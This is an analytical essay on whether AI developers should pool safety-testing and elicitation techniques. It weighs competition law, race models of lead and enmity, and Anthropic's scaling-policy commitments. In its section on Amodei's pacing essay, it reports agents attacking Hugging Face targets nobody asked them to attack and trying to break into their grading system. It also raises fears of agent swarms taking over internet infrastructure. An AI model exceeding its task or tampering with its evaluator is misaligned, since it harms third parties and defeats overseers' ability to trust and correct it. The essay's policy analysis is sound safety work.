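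A company could have separate staff for safety tests and products, and stop people from moving between the two for a year or so. That would make the tests worse, because the people who know a model best are often those who trained it, and the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to work closely with them. Separation would also be harder for a follower. A leader with hundreds of specialists can set up two teams, but a start-up with ten might need the same person to do both jobs. Leaders could therefore qualify for the exemption more easily than followers.

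An independent tester would avoid some of these problems. Each developer would give the tester access to its model, and the tester would run the pooled harness and report what the model could do. Followers would get stronger safety tests without learning how the harness worked. Abbott suggests independent administrators and access controls for other exchanges between competitors, such as work on privacy technology.

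The developer would probably want more than a score, though, because to fix a dangerous ability it would need to see how the model carried out the task. The record of that attempt would reveal many of the harness's instructions and tools. The tester could remove these details, but doing so might also remove what the developer needed to find the cause.

It would also be difficult to prove where a technique in a product came from. Suppose a follower keeps the shared harness within its safety team, and six months later its product has a similar kind of memory. The follower might have got the idea from the pool, a published paper, open-source software or a new employee, or discovered it independently. In the VERSE experiments, an automated editor working on five different models tended to build the same tools each time. A company that kept dated records of its own experiments would have a better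 chance of convincing a court that it had developed a technique itself.

Losing the exemption wouldn't make the pool illegal. The court would apply ordinary competition law, probably the rule of reason, under which better products for customers count in the pool's favor. This would be awkward for the follower, which would have to argue that customers benefited from the technique being in its product after first arguing that it had kept the technique out.

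Developers who expect to use the techniques commercially would do better to plan for that from the beginning. They could set up an ordinary research venture under the 1993 Act, file the public notice, and let every member use the results. They would give up the chance of a full exemption, but they wouldn't have to prove that their engineers had kept useful ideas out of their other work. The exemption suits jailbreaks and pathogen prompts much better, since few product teams would want to use them.

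## Whether a smaller lead makes developers race

The safety objection to a pool runs roughly like this:

1. A pool shortens the leader's lead.
2. Caution costs more when the lead is short, because a developer that spends three months on safety may lose first place.
3. Followers reach dangerous capabilities sooner, so more companies have them, and some of those companies will test carelessly or guard their models badly.
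4. The pool therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, unless better testing prevents more harm than this adds.

A harness that works best on strong models would instead lengthen the lead and give the leader more time for caution. But the followers' models would also improve, so more companies would still reach dangerous capabilities early. The worries that the leader will rush and that more companies will have dangerous models therefore need separate evidence.

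### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which the leader may sacrifice safety to stay ahead. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

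Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

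*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead, the enmity is 0.5 and a pool halves the lead. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6. The follower would prefer that to letting the leader win, which would be worth only 0.4 to it. To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4, which triples the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.6.

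A leader that starts 0.6 ahead could lose a sixth of its lead without giving up any safety. A pool may also change the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce it, along with merging projects and agreeing on common aims. If a pool halves both the lead and the enmity, as in the last row of the table, the risk goes back to 20%. In this race, a pool lowers the risk if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

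The AutoSaddler figures implied that the gap in ability shrank by about a fifth when a leader shared a harness it was already using. A pool with that effect would have to cut enmity by more than a fifth to offset the smaller gap. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies or how much capability a team would gain by dropping every precaution, which is the unit of capability in the race.

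The leader's precautions depend only on the team directly behind it. If a pool lifts the fifth-best developer to fourth, the gap at the top and the leader's safety level stay the same. In September 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier. If he is right, helping a developer six months behind would do little to hurry either company, but a harness passed between the two could have a large effect on their pace.

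### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team draw its capability at random, between zero and a maximum they call μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than skimping on safety. They then vary the number of teams and what the teams know. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
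|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If teams have no information, each of two teams has an even chance of winning, while each of five has a one-in-five chance. A team suffers from its recklessness only if it wins, so it is less likely to suffer when there are five teams. If teams have full information, extra teams do harm because they narrow the average gap between first and second, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

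Knowledge raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

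A pool of elicitation techniques could raise the risk by turning a distant follower into a contender, in effect adding a team to the race. It would also spread information, because engineers who explain a harness tend to reveal what their unreleased models can do with it. Elicitation also shows developers what their own models can do, and even that knowledge is dangerous in this race.

This last result is a poor guide to whether developers should test their models. Real developers test because they don't know how likely their AI is to cause a disaster, but the racing teams always know, so they would learn nothing about safety from testing. The race includes the harm that a pool might do by narrowing a lead but leaves out the main benefit its supporters expect, so it can't show whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

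The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Later modellers added luck to the race and found that revealing everyone's capability was the most dangerous arrangement only when a small advantage nearly guaranteed victory. When a small advantage mattered less, revealing capabilities was safer than keeping them private. AI companies have already overtaken one another several times, so a lead seems less decisive in the real race than in the original model, though a company whose AI could build its own successors might be much harder to catch.

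Only the winner of this race can cause a disaster, so the race does not address the worry that several companies will hold dangerous models at once.

### Why competition law likes close rivals

Economists have studied a similar race in ordinary industries, and they count the extra effort as a benefit. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) theorized that fiercer competition encourages firms that are level to innovate and discourages firms that are behind. Innovation across industries would therefore rise with competition and then fall, in an inverted U. They found strong evidence of this pattern in British firms' US patents.

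A small example shows why the same pressure affects firms differently. Suppose a leading firm earns 50, a lagging firm earns nothing, and two level firms earn 20 each when competition between them is mild. A firm that pulls ahead of a level rival then gains 30, and one that catches up gains 20. If competition between level firms is fierce and they earn only 5 each, pulling ahead gains 45 and catching up gains 5. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and leaves the lagging firm with little.

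In such a market, a pool that let a follower catch up with the leader would give both a strong reason to pull ahead again. A competition authority would hope for this, but someone worried about catastrophe would fear that the leader would rush.

The study by Aghion and colleagues supports the claim that a narrower gap speeds up research, but it doesn't show whether the companies would cut back on testing to go faster. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, and most industries they studied had no disaster to avoid. Close rivals could also compete on safety if customers, staff or regulators rewarded it.

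A leader that shares its know-how once can still pull ahead later, but a standing promise to share every new technique would weaken the incentive to invent, as in the carmakers' case. The companies would probably put more effort into whatever they don't share, such as larger training runs, so even a permanent pool might change what they compete on more than it slows the race.

Aghion and colleagues also predicted that the average gap between leaders and followers grows as competition intensifies. A pool that narrowed the gap might therefore not keep it narrow for long.

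### Anthropic's promise to wait

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk now links the company's caution to its lead. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, what Anthropic will do on its own depends partly on its rivals. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the danger from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

The relevant promises cover only what the company calls highly capable models. Version 3.0 described these as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There are two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and release:

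- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

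Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet.

Because of this promise, a pool that shortens Anthropic's lead could directly reduce its caution. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and regarded three months as the shortest significant lead, it could wait five months. If a pool cut its lead to five months, it could wait only two. These figures are hypothetical, and the company says it will often have to rely on its own judgment. Its nearest competitor may also be only weeks behind, in which case Anthropic has no significant lead for a pool to reduce. The usual estimates that followers lag by four to eight months don't measure the gap between the leading developers.

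A promise to match careful competitors works even for a developer with no lead. It requires strong evidence about their precautions, and a pool could supply some of it, since members who test together learn how thoroughly the others test. This differs from knowing a rival's capability, which is the knowledge that is harmful in the race model.

Anthropic's policy is limited evidence of how developers behave. It shows that one company expects a lead to affect how long it would wait, but not that a company with a long lead would actually wait, or would spend the time on safety instead of products. It also isn't clear that a shrinking lead caused the policy change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might revise its main commitments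 if other developers weren't making similar ones.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, Anthropic has since stressed that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the promises don't cover. A leader without a significant lead can therefore still choose to be careful, but is no longer obliged to.

### A leader asks everyone to slow down

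Anthropic's chief executive went further in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, going after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

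He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals, but did not commit to slowing down alone. This fits the idea that companies will accept light precautions whatever their position but need a lead, an agreement or a law before they accept burdensome ones.

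Critics noted that Anthropic could gain from the restraint it was calling for. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was "currently winning that AI race" and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may call for restraint because its position lets it think about more than survival, which would support the safety objection. It may also want rivals to stop catching up. Either motive would lead to the same essay, so the essay's timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons for writing it.

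The reactions don't distinguish between the motives either. Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, so some companies that were not in the lead also said they wanted to slow down. But a company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown that binds everyone than by slowing down alone, and a company that is behind might even benefit from a shared slowdown.

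If the companies in a pool had all agreed to the same limit on pace and outsiders could check it, a runner-up couldn't win by cutting corners, and a leader could share a harness without having to hurry afterwards. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead in AI. He concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support, as the debate over antitrust exemptions also suggests.

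The lead over companies outside the agreement would then matter more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. A closed pool among companies that had agreed to slow down would be consistent with this, but a pool that published its harnesses would help the developers he wants to keep behind.

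Whether governments will support such an agreement is uncertain. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That November, Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

In the same essay, Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If rivals speed up whenever the leader moves further ahead, keeping its techniques out of a pool to protect its lead could also speed everyone up.

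### Does openness prevent later surprises?

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) defends publishing test tasks, results, accounts of what AI agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in how to build them. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. Much of this material would go into an elicitation pool.

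He begins with what he calls an overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models but, in his illustration, perhaps only millions on the agents built around them. If agents mattered a lot, a little extra spending on them later could suddenly make AI far more capable. Finding the easy improvements early would use them up, so progress would be slower later.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety research as a day now, because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves. By these estimates, the half day gained later exactly makes up for the day lost now. He was therefore unsure whether better agents helped or harmed on balance,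 and he strongly discouraged building them as a way to improve safety.

Christiano's stronger argument is that a developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, and a government that does so will react too late. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. One reason is that people who build models already have a good sense of what those models can do, so published information mainly helps everyone else.

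That reason applies poorly to a closed pool, whose members need the information least and are best placed to turn it into products. Officials and independent researchers would learn nothing. Christiano's argument is a stronger case for publishing test results than for exchanging harnesses privately.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

- One doubted that agents would go on working in steps that people can follow. He expected developers to train them directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make them hard to check.
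- Another thought that working on agents now would also make people better at building them, so that they could do more with each stronger model that came along.
- A third said the answer depends on what would have happened anyway. Testing an agent that somebody was about to build does little harm, but building a better one that nobody would have tried is another matter.
- Someone else pointed out that the next jump in capability might itself be the dangerous one, in which case there would be no later period in which to recover the lost time.
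- Companies might also compete for the highest score on a dangerous test. One reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models, without saying which model achieved it.

The first objection has become stronger since 2023. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they seriously cheated on their goals. In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to break into the system grading them. Companies also now compete hard to build harnesses, so there is probably less overhang left, and a day of extra speed now may be offset by less than half a day of slower progress later.

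None of this undermines the claim that people need to know what models can do. The doubtful reader who expected agents to become hard to check still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. A pool could follow the suggestion about scores quite easily by telling outsiders which dangerous tasks at least one model can now complete, while keeping the harness private and not ranking its members.

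### Followers that find their own dangers

A follower may already have a dangerous model without knowing it. Even at Anthropic, a leading developer, some tests in the first year of its policy left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities was low, but a follower with a smaller testing team could easily miss more.

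Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques even if their models lag behind. But many small, lagging developers have made no such commitment, because the code is voluntary and covers only the most advanced models.

If three leading developers share the best techniques only among themselves, a signatory that is behind could struggle to meet the standard because it doesn't know what those techniques are. Letting that signatory into the pool would help it meet the standard, but would also help it build a better product. If an outside tester ran the pooled harness on its behalf, the signatory would get the test results with less of the commercial benefit.

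Finding a danger helps only if the company acts on it. Suppose a tenth of a follower's new versions would be dangerous in customers' hands, and its tests catch 40% of these. A pooled harness raises that to 80%, but the company also puts the harness in its product, which makes 15% of versions dangerous. If the company fixes or withholds every dangerous version it catches, the share that reaches customers falls from 6% to 3%. If it acts on only half of them, the share rises from 8% to 9%. With these made-up figures, pooling reduces the share only if the company acts on more than five of every eight dangerous versions it catches.

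A short lead could make a company less willing to look for dangerous capabilities in its models. GovAI describes a perverse incentive in Anthropic's earlier policy. Admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. A follower trying to catch up has a similar reason not to test its models hard. A better harness won't change that, but a requirement to show the results to somebody outside the company might.

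The pool looks better if customers could have obtained the harness anyway. In that case, 15% of the follower's versions are dangerous with or without the pool. If the company acts on half of what it finds, the pool reduces the share that reaches customers from 12% to 9%. This matters most for open-weight models, since a developer that tries the harness before releasing a model can still withhold it.

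### When each side is right

The worry that pooling techniques will hurry the leader is most convincing when the pool gives a close runner-up a technique the leader already has. The leader must also have a long enough lead to use and intend to spend it on safety. If the top companies are already level, there is no lead for the pool to remove. If the leader would have spent the time on new products, shortening the lead does little harm to safety.

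Sharing techniques could also leave more companies with dangerous models, whether or not a smaller lead makes developers race. This worry is strongest when the techniques would otherwise stay secret for a long time and some members of the pool have poor security or ignore their own test results. Even a developer far from the frontier can pose this danger, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone build a weapon.

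Supporters of a pool have the better case when outsiders would soon discover the techniques anyway, because secrecy would delay them only briefly and testers badly need to know which techniques to expect. Their case is also stronger when members must act on what they find and let someone check that they have. It is stronger still if the leaders have agreed on how fast to develop AI, because a runner-up then gains less by skipping precautions.

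The same pool could meet these conditions for jailbreaks and pathogen tests but not for a programming harness that only the leader had. Sharing that harness would immediately narrow the lead, and whether that was worth it would depend on what the follower did with the test results.
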